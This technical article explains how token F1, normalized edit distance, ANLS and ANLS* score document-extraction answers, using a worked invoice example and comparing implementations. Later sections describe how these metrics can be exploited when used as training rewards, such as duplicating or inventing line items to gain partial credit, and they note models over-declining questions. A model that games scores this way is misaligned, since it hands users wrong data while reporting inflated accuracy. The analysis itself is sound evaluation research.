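# Fuzzy string similarity metrics in document extraction and how they can be exploited

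## Why is extracted text scored by similarity instead of exact match?

Document extraction turns a page, usually a scan or a PDF, into a few named values that other software can use. Companies use it on invoices, receipts, bank checks, forms and contracts. An invoice, for example, holds the purchase date, a description of the goods, quantities, unit prices and tax, which accountants need for their books. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty to layout, which changes with the vendor, the language and the fonts.

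Document extraction turns a document into a record made up of named fields. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model receives the image of a check and returns four fields (payee, amount, date and bank) in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Other records are much larger. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson and Pennington (2026) paired 35 PDF documents with 12,867 fields that a program can check. None of the models they tested produced a valid output for a financial-reporting record with 369 fields. Checking that many fields by hand each time a model changes is impractical, so a program does it, and it needs a rule for how much credit to give each answer.

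Document question answering is the same task done one field at a time. The system receives a page and a question and returns a short answer. *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) contains 50,000 questions on 12,767 images of industry documents, most of them from 1960 to 2000. One question asks for the ZIP code on a letter, and the answer is 80202. The question writers had to copy each answer verbatim from the page, and they asked mostly for dates, titles, totals, amounts and names, so answering a question often means extracting the value of a form field.

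Suppose a paper merchant sends an invoice. The vendor is "Harbor Paper Supply", the invoice number is "INV-20417", the date is "2026-03-12", the total is "1,284.50", and the payment terms are "net 30 days", which gives the buyer thirty days to pay. These five strings are the gold values, the reference answers a program uses to score each field. The page reads "payment terms net 30 days from receipt of goods", but whoever prepared the gold values kept only "net 30 days".

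### What exact match does to a good reading

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it equals the gold value after normalization (clean-up such as lowercasing or removing punctuation) and 0 otherwise. A single wrong character can therefore reduce the score to 0. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into characters, makes such small mistakes on old faxes and poor scans. The table shows four possible answers for the invoice, with lowercasing as the only normalization. The last column gives their scores under ANLS (Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity), which measures similarity by the number of character edits between the answer and the gold value, relative to their length, and sets low similarities to zero.

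| Field | Gold value | Answer | Difference | Exact match | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vendor | Harbor Paper Supply | Harb0r Paper Supply | a zero for the letter o | 0 | 0.95 |
| number | INV-20417 | INV- 20417 | a stray space | 0 | 0.90 |
| total | 1,284.50 | 1284.50 | no comma | 0 | 0.88 |
| date | 2026-03-12 | 12 March 2026 | another format | 0 | 0 |

A bookkeeper would accept the total and the date as they are and could correct the other two fields in seconds. Exact match gives this system the same score as one that returned four blanks.

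More normalization helps a little. Deleting punctuation makes the extracted total match the gold value, but it also makes "1,284.50" and "128,450" the same string. Similarity scores can handle misread and stray characters, but not a change of format. The extracted date is correct, yet it is written so differently from the gold value that ANLS also scores it zero. Recognizing that the two dates match requires a method that can parse them.

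Strict comparison is also vulnerable to errors in the gold values. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a benchmark on long documents, says the original metric "measures string identity, not correctness". Its audit examined questions that a system had answered confidently but scored zero on. In a meaningful share of them, the system's answer was right, or at least as defensible as the answer key. Such errors lower a strong system's score more than a weak one's, since the weak system would have missed the question anyway.

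### Where token F1 and ANLS came from

Token F1 comes from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a text-only reading test with 107,785 question-answer pairs on Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. *SQuAD* reports both exact match and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated from the words that the answer and the gold value share. Both scores ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

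They then scored people in the same way, using one person's answer as the prediction and the other people's answers as gold values. People scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Most mismatches occurred because one reader included a phrase that another left out, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and few came from real disagreement. People came to track progress on the test by F1. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses it to date when systems overtook people, in September 2018.

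Token F1 was meant to allow for competent readers disagreeing about where an answer starts and ends, not for misread characters. On the invoice, for example, a careful reader could mark the payment terms as either "net 30 days" or "net 30 days from receipt of goods". The difference hardly matters in a reading test, but it matters more when the string goes into a database column and a payment program has to calculate a due date from it.

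ANLS was designed to tolerate OCR errors. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 31,791 questions on 23,038 photographs, nearly all of everyday scenes. The questions can be answered only by reading text in the picture, such as a shop sign, a bus route or a price. A model could find the right sign but misread a letter or two, and plain accuracy would then be 0. In one of the paper's examples, the label in the photograph reads "GemOro" and the OCR baseline returned "gemors". In another, the sponsor of an event is "kia" and the same baseline answered "kin". *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019), which reports on the competition they ran with the dataset, describes the aim as a metric that "responds softly to answer mismatches due to OCR imperfections". The score drops to zero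 below a cut-off, which was meant to separate misreading the right text from choosing the wrong text.

Similarity scoring was also practical because it allowed for small deviations from the reference answer, so Biten and his co-authors mostly kept a single answer per question. TextVQA, a rival dataset, had ten people answer each question and accepted any answer that at least three of them gave. When Biten's team collected ten answers for a sample of 1,000 questions, the majority agreed with the original answer in 84.1% of cases.

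Biten and colleagues observe that ANLS "generally tracks accuracy", and their tables support this when good systems are compared with bad ones, but the two metrics can rank systems with similar scores differently. On the version of their task that supplies 100 candidate words per image, a baseline that ignored the question and returned the most confidently recognized text scored 0.145 by ANLS. A model that used the question scored 0.136, although it had more answers exactly right (10.34% against 8.89%). In the competition's hardest task, which supplied no list of candidate words, the entry that Biten and colleagues name as the best, VTA, led the runner-up, QAQ, by 0.282 to 0.256 in ANLS, but QAQ had slightly more exact answers (19.19% against 18.13%). These are small gaps between weak systems, and I would not be surprised by a few such reversals under any pair of metrics.

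Mathew and colleagues adopted ANLS as the primary metric for DocVQA a year later because "no OCR is perfect", and also reported exact-match accuracy. Mathew, Bagal and colleagues (2021), in *InfographicVQA*, did the same for 30,035 questions on infographics, because more than 70% of the answers were again verbatim text from the image. Volunteers who answered the test questions scored 0.981 ANLS and 94.36% exact-match accuracy on DocVQA, and 0.980 and 95.70% on InfographicVQA.

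Because an exact answer always scores 1, the average score of the inexact answers can be calculated from those pairs of numbers. On DocVQA, the volunteers' inexact answers averaged about 0.66. Those of the best baseline in the same paper, a version of the language model BERT that scored 0.665 by ANLS and 55.77% by exact match, averaged about 0.24. People's inexact answers were mostly close to the gold string, while the model's mostly were not, which is roughly the result one would want from a score meant to tolerate slips. The averages don't show whether a given answer received credit for a slip or for a different value with a similar spelling.

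Edit distance was a natural choice for people who worked on OCR, since they already measured their systems with it. The usual figure is the character error rate, and a rate of 5% means one character in twenty needs correcting. Beyene and Dancy (2026), in *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics*, object that edit distance treats all errors the same. They write about old newspapers, where a scrambled column can matter more than a misread letter. The objection also applies to invoices, where a wrong letter in "Supply" and a wrong digit in the total each count as one edit.

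The case for soft scoring is weakest on business documents. IIIT Hyderabad's *Competition Task* notes that the expected answers on these documents are mostly single numbers and concludes that classical accuracy suits them well. Nearly all of the most frequent answers in DocVQA are numbers too. Recent benchmarks have moved partway toward exact matching. *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (2026) applies strict tests first, which require a version number such as 1.2.3 to match exactly, and uses ANLS only when none of the strict conditions holds. Ferguson and Pennington let each field have its own metric, with exact match for identifiers and a tolerance for quantities.

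ANLS is still in use, though. *From Pixels to Structure* (2026) compares document-to-JSON models by character error rate, an F1 score and ANLS*, which extends ANLS to whole records. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) scores DocVQA by ANLS and warns that a higher score on a question need not mean an exact answer. That warning matters more now that scores are high. *NEXT* (2026) lists DocVQA test scores of 98.11 for people and 97.28 and 97.25 for the two best single models, a gap so small that partial credit for a handful of answers is enough to reverse the order of the two models.

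### Measuring a system and training one

All of these scores were first used to compare finished systems, so scoring had no effect on the answers. If ANLS gives a wrong total most of the credit, the published score is somewhat too high, but a reader who knows this can also check exact-match accuracy.

Developers choose between designs by their scores. *NEXT* reports the ANLS gain from each step of its training recipe, with 0.48 points for one change to the data and 0.23 for the next. This is already a search for whatever raises the score, but it is slow, and people try only a few options and can read the outputs before choosing one.

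Reinforcement learning automates the search. The model being trained is called the policy because it is treated as a rule for choosing outputs, and training adjusts it to increase a number called the reward. *DocThinker* (2025) describes a common procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy generates a group of different answers. A fixed rule compares each answer with the gold value and assigns it a reward. The update then makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. This repeats across the training questions, and no person reads the answers between updates.

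An evaluation score can serve as that fixed rule almost unchanged. *Doc-V* (2026) rewards its policy with ANLS, including the cut-off, but switches to exact match for answers that look like identifiers. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 10,000 real invoices, uses its evaluation protocol of arithmetic checks and format rules directly as a training signal. This is attractive because developers then train for what they will later report.

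Over many samples, the policy might give the payment terms of the Harbor Paper invoice as "net 30 days", "net 60 days", or the whole line from the page. An evaluation only records a score for each answer, but training uses the scores to make some kinds of answer more common. The update contains no information about why an answer scored well, so credit meant for a misread character has the same effect as credit for a correct reading. If the whole line scored better on average than the policy's attempts at a short answer, the policy would drift toward whole lines, whether or not anyone could compute the due date more reliably from them.

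An exploit is a way to raise the score without making the extracted value more correct. Training can reinforce an exploit if the policy occasionally produces outputs that score higher than they should, even if the policy has no intent to exploit the scorer and no representation of it.

The original argument for soft scoring does not cover using the score as a reward. Biten et al. were considering errors that OCR would make under any metric, for which partial credit is reasonable. When a model is trained with the score as its reward, the errors it makes depend partly on how much credit they receive.

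## How are token F1, normalized edit distance and ANLS computed?

Each metric compares an answer with a gold value and gives a score from 0 to 1, which papers often multiply by 100. The scoring program first cleans up both strings, and for amounts and dates this step can matter more than the formula.

### Token F1

Token F1 compares words. Rajpurkar and colleagues treat the answer and the gold value as bags of tokens, which means that word order does not matter but repetition does. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the gold value. Recall is the share of the gold value's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

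F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both strings. In an example from a Stanford project handout, the answer is "Einstein" and the gold value is "Albert Einstein", so precision is 100%, recall is 50%, and F1 is 66.67%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average, which would be 75%.

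Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* reproduces the whole scoring program. It cleans both strings in this order:

1. Change all letters to lowercase.
2. Delete punctuation, leaving nothing in its place.
3. Remove "a", "an" and "the" where they stand alone as words.
4. Split what remains at the spaces.

Suppose the gold value for the vendor on the Harbor Paper invoice is "Harbor Paper Supply" and a model extracts "The Harbor Paper Co., Inc." Lowercasing the model's answer and removing the punctuation and article leaves "harbor paper co inc". Two of these four words, "harbor" and "paper", match words in the three-word gold value, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57.

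If a word occurs twice in the answer and once in the gold value, the script counts it as shared once. If a question has several accepted answers, the script calculates F1 against each and keeps the highest. It then averages these scores over all questions, with 0 for any question the system did not answer. The script computes exact match the same way, but checks whether the two cleaned strings are identical instead of calculating F1.

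### What the clean-up does to numbers

Removing punctuation before scoring is harmless when it deletes a comma after "Co.", but in a number it can delete the decimal point. Both "12.50" and "1,250" become "1250", so an answer of 1,250 to a gold value of 12.50 gets a token F1 of 1, although the amount is a hundred times too large. Adding exact match does not reveal the error, because it uses the same clean-up and also gives 1.

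Removing punctuation also removes signs, so a credit note for "-1,284.50", or "(1,284.50)" in accountants' notation, becomes the same string as an invoice for "1,284.50". Different dates can also become identical. "1/11/2026" and "11/1/2026" both become "1112026", although they are different days under either the American or the European convention.

Some of these collisions help. Both "1.284,50", the usual way to write the invoice total in much of Europe, and "$1,284.50" correctly match "1,284.50". But the script deletes only ASCII punctuation, which includes the dollar sign but not the euro sign, so "€1,284.50" becomes "€128450", which doesn't match "128450" and scores 0.

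An identifier's token F1 score can depend on how the model outputs a hyphen. Normalization turns the invoice number "INV-20417" into the single word "inv20417". If the model drops the hyphen, the answer still scores 1. If it replaces the hyphen with a space, the answer becomes two words, neither of which matches, and scores 0. Removing articles also distorts scores on forms. "Suite A" becomes "suite", so the answer "Suite" receives full credit. A gold value that consists only of the letter "A", such as a grade or a plan type, becomes an empty string. The correct answer then scores 1 on exact match but 0 on token F1, because there are no words left to match.

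Rajpurkar and colleagues had little reason to worry about this with SQuAD. Dates and other numbers make up 19.8% of its answers, and systems selected their answers from clean text, so they could not misplace a decimal point. Hugging Face's code for the second version of SQuAD still uses the same clean-up rules. They suit invoices and forms much less well, because a decimal point or minus sign there can change the value.

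### Edit distance and edit similarity

Edit distance compares characters. Let D(i, j) be the least number of edits that turn the first i characters of the gold value into the first j characters of the answer. Turning i characters into an empty string takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i. Producing j characters from an empty string takes j insertions, so D(0, j) = j. Every other value depends on three that are already known:

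D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c

Here c is 0 if character i of the gold value matches character j of the answer, and 1 otherwise. The three options correspond to deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one.

The next table applies the rule to the gold value "12.50" (down the side) and the answer "1,250" (along the top).

| | start | 1 | comma | 2 | 5 | 0 |
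|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **point** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **0** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The cell where the row for "2" meets the column for "2" copies the 1 diagonally above it to the left, because the characters match. That 1 counts the comma inserted to turn "1" into "1,". The bottom right cell holds the edit distance between the full strings, which is 2. The two edits can be inserting the comma and deleting the decimal point, or replacing the "2" with a comma and the point with a "2".

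Two edits matter more in a short string than in a long one, so the next step divides the number of edits by the length of the longer string. "Normalized" refers to this division, not to text clean-up. Both strings have five characters, so the normalized distance is 2/5 and the edit similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Both values always lie between 0 and 1, because substituting every character of the shorter string and inserting the rest never takes more edits than the longer string has characters.

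Comparing strings position by position is simpler than computing edit distance, but one missing character shifts every later character out of alignment. The Hamming similarity in textacy, a Python library for working with text, compares strings this way. For "INV-20417" and "INV20417", it counts six differences, because without the hyphen each digit moves one place to the left, and it returns 0.33. Edit distance counts one deletion, for a similarity of 0.89.

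### ANLS

ANLS adds a cut-off, a choice among accepted answers, and an average. Biten and colleagues first define a score s for one answer and one gold value, using the normalized distance NL:

s = 1 − NL if NL is less than 0.5

s = 0 if NL is 0.5 or more

For each question, ANLS takes the highest s over all accepted answers. It then averages these over the N questions:

ANLS = (1/N) × the sum, over all questions, of the highest s for that question

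Biten and colleagues do not specify the divisor in NL. For DocVQA, *Keep Images in Sight* defines it as the length of the longer string, which is the usual interpretation.

Because of the cut-off, a single question scores either 0 or somewhere above 0.5, up to 1. The 0.5 cut-off is a rule of thumb that uses spelling to tell misread text from wrongly chosen text. It works best when the competing pieces of text look different from each other, as the words on a street sign usually do.

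Taking the highest score allows for different wordings, which edit distance handles badly. One question in Biten's dataset asks for the exit number on a street sign and accepts both "2" and "Exit 2". The similarity between these strings is only 0.17, so if only one were listed as correct, the other would score 0. Mathew and colleagues also take the highest score in InfographicVQA, which includes a second person's answer for each validation and test question and accepts the parts of a multi-part answer in any order.

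The PyPI package *ANLS*, based on the evaluation script for InfographicVQA, gives a worked example. The question asks for the soft drink company named on a red disk, and the accepted answers are "Coca Cola" and "Coca Cola Company". The answer "CocaCola" has a similarity of 0.89 to the shorter name and 0.47 to the longer one, so it scores 0.89. The answer "Cola" has similarities of 0.44 and 0.23, both below the cut-off, so it scores 0. A program can apply the cut-off before or after choosing the best accepted answer and get the same result, but it has to do so before averaging over questions.

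### The same answers under four scores

In the table below, exact match and token F1 use SQuAD's clean-up. Edit similarity and ANLS ignore case but keep punctuation. ANLS uses the formula from Biten and colleagues.

| Gold value | Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Edit similarity | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor Paper Supply | Harb0r Paper Supply | 0 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harbor Paper Supply | Harbor Paper | 0 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
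| Harbor Paper Supply | The Harbor Paper Co., Inc. | 0 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 |
| INV-20417 | INV- 20417 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2026-03-12 | 12 March 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1,284.50 | 1284.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1,284.50 | 128,450 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| net 30 days | 30 days net | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| net 30 days | net 60 days | 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Under token F1, one misread letter makes the whole word wrong, so "Harb0r" lowers the score by a third, while edit similarity barely changes. Changing the word order lowers edit similarity but not token F1. "30 days net" has the same three words as the gold value, so its token F1 is 1, but moving "net" to the end takes eight character edits out of a possible eleven, and ANLS drops to 0. The stray space in the invoice number is one edit under ANLS but a complete mismatch under token F1.

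Suppose a system returned "Harb0r Paper Supply", "INV- 20417", "12 March 2026", "1284.50" and "30 days net" for the five fields. Its average score is 0.20 by exact match, 0.53 by token F1, 0.63 by edit similarity and 0.54 by ANLS. The token F1 and ANLS averages are nearly equal, even though the two metrics give almost opposite scores for the invoice number and the payment terms. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that two metrics give high scores to the same answers.

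### Where implementations differ

Two programs can report different ANLS scores for the same answers. One reason is that they may treat a similarity of exactly 0.5 differently. For example, "The Harbor Paper Co., Inc." is 26 characters long and 13 edits away from the gold value. The formula from Biten and colleagues gives it a score of 0, but their explanation of the formula mentions only distances larger than 0.5, which would leave the score at 0.50. Similarly, the description on PyPI's page keeps a similarity of 0.5, while the formula there sets it to 0. *Keep Images in Sight* also sets it to 0.

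The difference hardly matters for long answers, since few of them have a similarity exactly at the cut-off. It matters more for two-digit numbers, where one wrong digit always gives a similarity of 0.5. If the gold value is "30" and the answer is "60", one version of ANLS gives no credit and the other gives half credit.

Implementations also differ in how they clean up strings before scoring. One Hugging Face ANLS function, for DocVQA, InfographicVQA and Biten's dataset, lowercases both strings, trims the ends and reduces any run of spaces to one. A double space therefore doesn't lower the score, but a missing space still counts as an edit. Adding SQuAD's rule of removing punctuation to this function would raise the score of "128,450" against "1,284.50" from 0.63 to 1.

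Some scoring programs also have to extract the answer from a longer output. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that still lists ANLS as its main score for DocVQA, asks models to write "ANSWER:" before the answer. If EvalScope did not remove that label, a correct "12" would become the ten-character string "answer: 12", with a similarity of 0.2 and an ANLS of 0. The final score alone can't show whether the program failed to extract the answer or the model failed to read the page.

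The divisor causes larger differences. odannyc (2019), in *Convert edit distance to ratio/similarity*, asked for a Python package called editdistance to return a similarity as well as a distance, and pointed to the function `Levenshtein.ratio` in another package as a model. The developer of RapidFuzz, a third string-comparison library, replied that this function does not calculate the usual normalized edit distance, despite its name. It allows only insertions and deletions, and it divides by the sum of the two lengths:

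ratio = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (length of answer + length of gold value)

For the strings in odannyc's question, "ab" and "abc", the ratio is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer string instead gives 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

Without substitutions, replacing a character takes a deletion and an insertion. RapidFuzz's *Levenshtein* documentation therefore gives a substitution a weight of 2 in the insertion-and-deletion version, while ordinary edit distance gives every kind of edit a weight of 1. In the package's R edition, *levenshtein_normalized_distance* uses the usual divisor, the length of the longer string. MMOCR, an OCR toolkit, does the same but sets the divisor to at least 1 so that two empty strings do not cause a division by zero.

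The ratio is like token F1 computed on characters. Token F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words, and the ratio is twice the number of characters that the two strings share in the same order, divided by their total length. The ratio is never lower than edit similarity. The two scores are equal for a simple misreading such as "Harb0r", but they can differ widely when text has moved or is missing. "30 days net" has an edit similarity of 0.27 to "net 30 days" and a ratio of 0.64. A program that used the ratio in the ANLS formula would give this answer 0.64 instead of 0.

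Mixing the two methods is worse. If a program counts a substitution as one edit but divides the number of edits by the sum of the lengths, any two strings of equal length with no characters in common get a similarity of 0.5. For example, "12" and "98" score 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

In the same discussion, another participant, bertsky, objected to dividing by the length of the longer string and preferred the length of the alignment, which counts every matched, substituted, inserted or deleted character. Aligning "abcde" with "bcdef" takes six places, so the two edits give a similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the usual method. This method also needs a rule for choosing between alignments with equally few edits. For example, "12.50" and "1,250" align in five places with two substitutions, giving 0.60, or in six with an insertion and a deletion, giving 0.67. Dividing by the length of the gold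 value alone, as error rates in speech and text recognition commonly do, can make the similarity negative, because a long answer can need more edits than the gold value has characters.

### Why "26" might score 0.5 against "12"

These details affect a published criticism of ANLS. In *Where is this coming from?*, Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025) use a DocVQA page with a table of the iron in various foods. For the question of how many milligrams are in enriched farina, the gold value is "12". They report a score of 0.5 for "26", which appears nowhere on the page, and 0 for "8.5", which is in the right column but belongs to another food. They argue that a good metric should prefer "8.5".

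Under the usual formula, "26" also scores 0, so the two wrong answers tie. Turning "12" into "26" takes two edits (substituting both digits, or deleting the "1" and adding a "6"), and the longer string has two characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/2 = 0.

The insertion-and-deletion ratio would explain the reported score. It counts the same two edits but divides them by four, which gives 0.5. It would also fit Nourbakhsh and colleagues' reason for the score, that "26" shares a digit with "12". The score would not be set to zero by the cut-off as they describe it, which applies only to similarities below 0.5. But they do not state which function they used, so this is only a possible explanation.

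Their other examples make it less likely. The table compares the scores they report with the two calculations, both before any cut-off.

| Gold value | Answer | Reported score | Edit similarity | Insertion-and-deletion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| up to 12 milligrams | up to 12 mgs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 2.72 | 2. 72 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| thursday 22 october | saturday 24 october | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
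| 18-29 year olds | 18-29 group | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| thursday 22 october | thursday | 0 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The last four reported scores match edit similarity, once the cut-off reduces 0.42 to 0. The ratio matches none of them, and it would have given "thursday" 0.59, which is above the cut-off. The score for "up to 12 mgs" fits neither method, although edit similarity would give 0.58 if the answer had no space before "mgs". The two odd scores come from the introductory illustration, while the four that fit come from a later table of model answers. An error in preparing the illustration is therefore at least as plausible as a different formula.

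The error does not refute the broader complaint that ANLS gives credit to wrong numbers, but it makes "26" a poor example. An answer of "126" to a gold value of "125" would have been safer, since it scores 0.67 under both the usual formula and the ratio.

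## How are lists, nested records and empty fields scored?

ANLS compares one string with another, but an invoice record has several fields, some of them blank, and a table with one row for each product. The simplest way to score the whole record is to average the scores of its fields. This method needs extra rules for list items in a different order, fields with no value on the page, and rows the model made up.

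### Lists

In *Document Collection Visual Question Answering*, Tito, Karatzas and Valveny (2021) posed 20 questions about a collection of 14,362 US candidate registration forms. One question asks in which years Anna M. Rivers ran for state senator. The answer is a list, 2016 and 2020, in any order.

A program could compare the answer with the gold list in every possible order, but ten items already have 3,628,800 orders. *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering* (2021), which reports on a competition with the same task, notes that some answers have more than 200 items. Tito and his co-authors instead pair the items of the two lists one to one, so that the total edit similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They find this pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955 that does not need to try every order. Their score, ANLSL (the last L stands for lists),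 is:

ANLSL = total edit similarity of the pairs / number of items in the longer list

Suppose the correct answer is "2016, 2020" and a model answers "2020, 1996". The two 2020s are paired, with a similarity of 1. The remaining pair, 1996 and 2016, match only in the final 6, so their similarity is 0.25. The score is 1.25/2, or 0.63. An answer of 2016 alone scores 0.5, and "2016, 2020, 1996" scores 0.67, so both missing and extra items lower the score. The published formula has no cut-off for low similarity, so 1996 still gets partial credit.

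### Questions with no answer

DocVQA has no unanswerable questions. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation* (Van Landeghem, Tito and colleagues, 2023) added them in DUDE, a dataset of 41,541 questions on 5,019 documents. The gold answer is "None" for 12.74% of the questions, for example because the question asks about an empty table cell. On these questions, an empty answer scores 1 and any text scores 0.

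The formula in the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2023) does not quite implement this rule. It subtracts the edit distance from 1 and then divides by the length of the longer string. This works for unanswerable questions, where the distance is 0 for an empty answer and 1 for any text. But the correct answer "New Delhi, India" has 16 characters, so it would get 1/16, which the cut-off reduces to 0. The supplement lists its score as 1.0, so the formula is probably a misprint for the usual edit similarity. With the corrected formula, however, a made-up ten-character answer to an unanswerable question would score 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, so the evaluation code presumably handles unanswerable questions separately.

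Under DUDE's rule, a system that never answers scores about 0.13 on the whole dataset. T5, a language model, scored 0.20 on the test set before any training on DUDE. On answerable questions, a blank and a completely wrong answer both score 0, so guessing can't lower the score. A blank is the better choice only when the chance that the question has no answer exceeds the expected score of a guess.

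Models differ greatly in how readily they leave a question unanswered. On the part of the test set with detailed annotations, the untrained T5 scored 0 on unanswerable questions, and a version trained on DUDE scored 53.92 out of 100. ChatGPT scored highest, with 77.45 after seeing four examples. However, Van Landeghem and colleagues found that the large language models labeled 55% of abstractive questions (those whose answer does not appear verbatim in the document) as unanswerable, when only 10% were. Some of ChatGPT's high score may therefore come from declining too often.

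### How ANLS* scores a whole record

*ANLS\* - A Universal Document Processing Metric for Generative Large Language Models* (Peer, Schöpf and colleagues, 2025) combines these rules into one metric, first published in 2024. The metric accepts any combination of strings, lists, dictionaries (sets of named fields), alternatives and missing values. For example, an invoice can be a dictionary that contains a list of line items, each of which is also a dictionary.

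ANLS* divides the points an answer earns by a length, which is roughly the number of single values in the gold record plus any that the model invented. The metric computes both numbers recursively, starting from the single values:

| Type of gold value | Points | Length |
|---|---|---|
| String | edit similarity, or 0 if it is below 0.5 | 1 |
| Missing value (None) | 1 if the answer is also None | 1 |
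| Alternatives | points for the alternative that scores highest | length for that alternative |
| List | total points of the paired items | total length of the pairs, plus every value in unpaired items on either side |
| Dictionary | total points for the keys that both records have | total length for those keys, plus every value under a key that only one record has |

An answer of the wrong type, such as a sentence where the gold value is a dictionary, earns no points. In that case, the length is the number of values in the answer or the gold value, whichever has more. The metric compares numbers as strings, so 0.199999999 scores 0 against 0.2.

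The Harbor Paper invoice has five fields outside the table: vendor, number, date, total and terms. Suppose its table has these three line items, which add up to the total of 1,284.50:

| Description | Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| copy paper A4 | 130 | 650.00 |
| copy paper A3 | 55 | 550.00 |
| kraft envelopes | 13 | 84.50 |

The gold record contains 14 values, five outside the table and nine inside it. A model extracts everything correctly except the A3 row, which it replaces with a second copy of the A4 row.

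ANLS* compares every extracted row with every gold row and uses the pairing with the highest total score. One copy of the A4 row goes with the gold A4 row, the envelope row goes with its gold counterpart, and the second A4 copy goes with the gold A3 row. In that last pair, the description scores 0.92 because only the last character differs, the quantity scores 0, and the amount scores 0.83 because "650.00" is one digit away from "550.00". The row earns 1.76 points out of 3. The full record earns 5 + 3 + 3 + 1.76 = 12.76 points out of 14, a score of 0.91.

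The repeated row gets more than half credit even though none of its values come from the A3 line. The extracted amounts add up to 1,384.50, which is 100 more than the invoice total, but ANLS* does not check sums.

If the model had left out the A3 row, its score would have been 11/14, or 0.79. Repeating a row it had already extracted raises this to 0.91 without adding any correct information. Filling the gap cannot lower the score, because the length already includes the missing row. If the model had extracted all three rows correctly and then repeated one, the score would have fallen from 1 to 14/17, or 0.82. Filling in rows therefore helps a model only if it can roughly estimate how many there should be.

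Pairing can match a correct item to the wrong gold value. Suppose the gold list is 12.50 and 12.75, and the answer is 12.50 and 18.60. Pairing the two 12.50s scores 1 point, but leaves 18.60 with 12.75, and their similarity of 0.4 becomes 0 after the cut-off. If the pairs are crossed, the answer's 12.50 has a similarity of 0.6 to the gold 12.75, and 18.60 has a similarity of 0.6 to the gold 12.50, for a total of 1.2 points. The algorithm therefore selects the crossed pairs, and the list scores 0.6 instead of 0.5. Without the cut-off, pairing the two 12.50s would score higher, with 1.4 points to 1.2.

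The ANLS* package on PyPI can return the version of the gold record that it matched to the answer, so a developer can see which items it paired. In the package's own example, it pairs the leftover words "be" and "is". This pair scores zero, but someone who reads the output as a list of corrections might think the model had misread one word as the other.

### Empty, padded and mislabeled records

The table below applies three scoring rules to faulty versions of the Harbor Paper record. Apart from the fault described, every value is correct. The plain average looks up each gold field in the answer and ignores everything else. ANLSL treats all 14 values as one unordered list.

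| Output | Plain average | ANLSL on all values | ANLS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three invented line items at the end | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Invoice number and terms under each other's keys | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Vendor under the key "supplier" | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

An empty record scores 0 under all three rules because every gold field has a value. Real forms are often mostly blank. If only two of a form's ten fields are filled in, a plain average that uses DUDE's rule gives an empty record 0.8, because each of the eight correct blanks earns a full point. ANLS* gives it 0 because it leaves out any dictionary key whose value is None. A correct blank then earns nothing, but an invented value still counts as an extra field and lowers the score. If all ten gold fields are blank, an empty record has 0 points and a length of 0, so the formula is undefined.

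A score of 0 for an empty record also doesn't show whether the model failed to read the page or never produced an answer. When a request to a model still failed after five retries, Peer and his co-authors recorded an ANLS* of 0. They also attribute Gemini 1.5 Pro's low scores on SROIE, a set of receipts, to a safety filter that often reacted to the address field by mistake.

The plain average excludes invented line items, so they do not affect the score. ANLSL and ANLS* add them to the denominator, so nine invented values reduce a perfect score from 14/14 to 14/23. ANLS* ignores an invented key if its value is None, so a model can return a fixed set of keys and set the unused ones to None without lowering its score.

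ANLSL ignores keys, so it gives full marks as long as every value appears somewhere, while ANLS* compares values only under the same key. If the model labels the vendor's name "supplier" instead of "vendor", ANLS* counts one missing field and one invented field, and the record scores 0.87. Leaving the vendor blank would have scored 0.93, although a person could use the mislabeled name and would have to look up the missing one.

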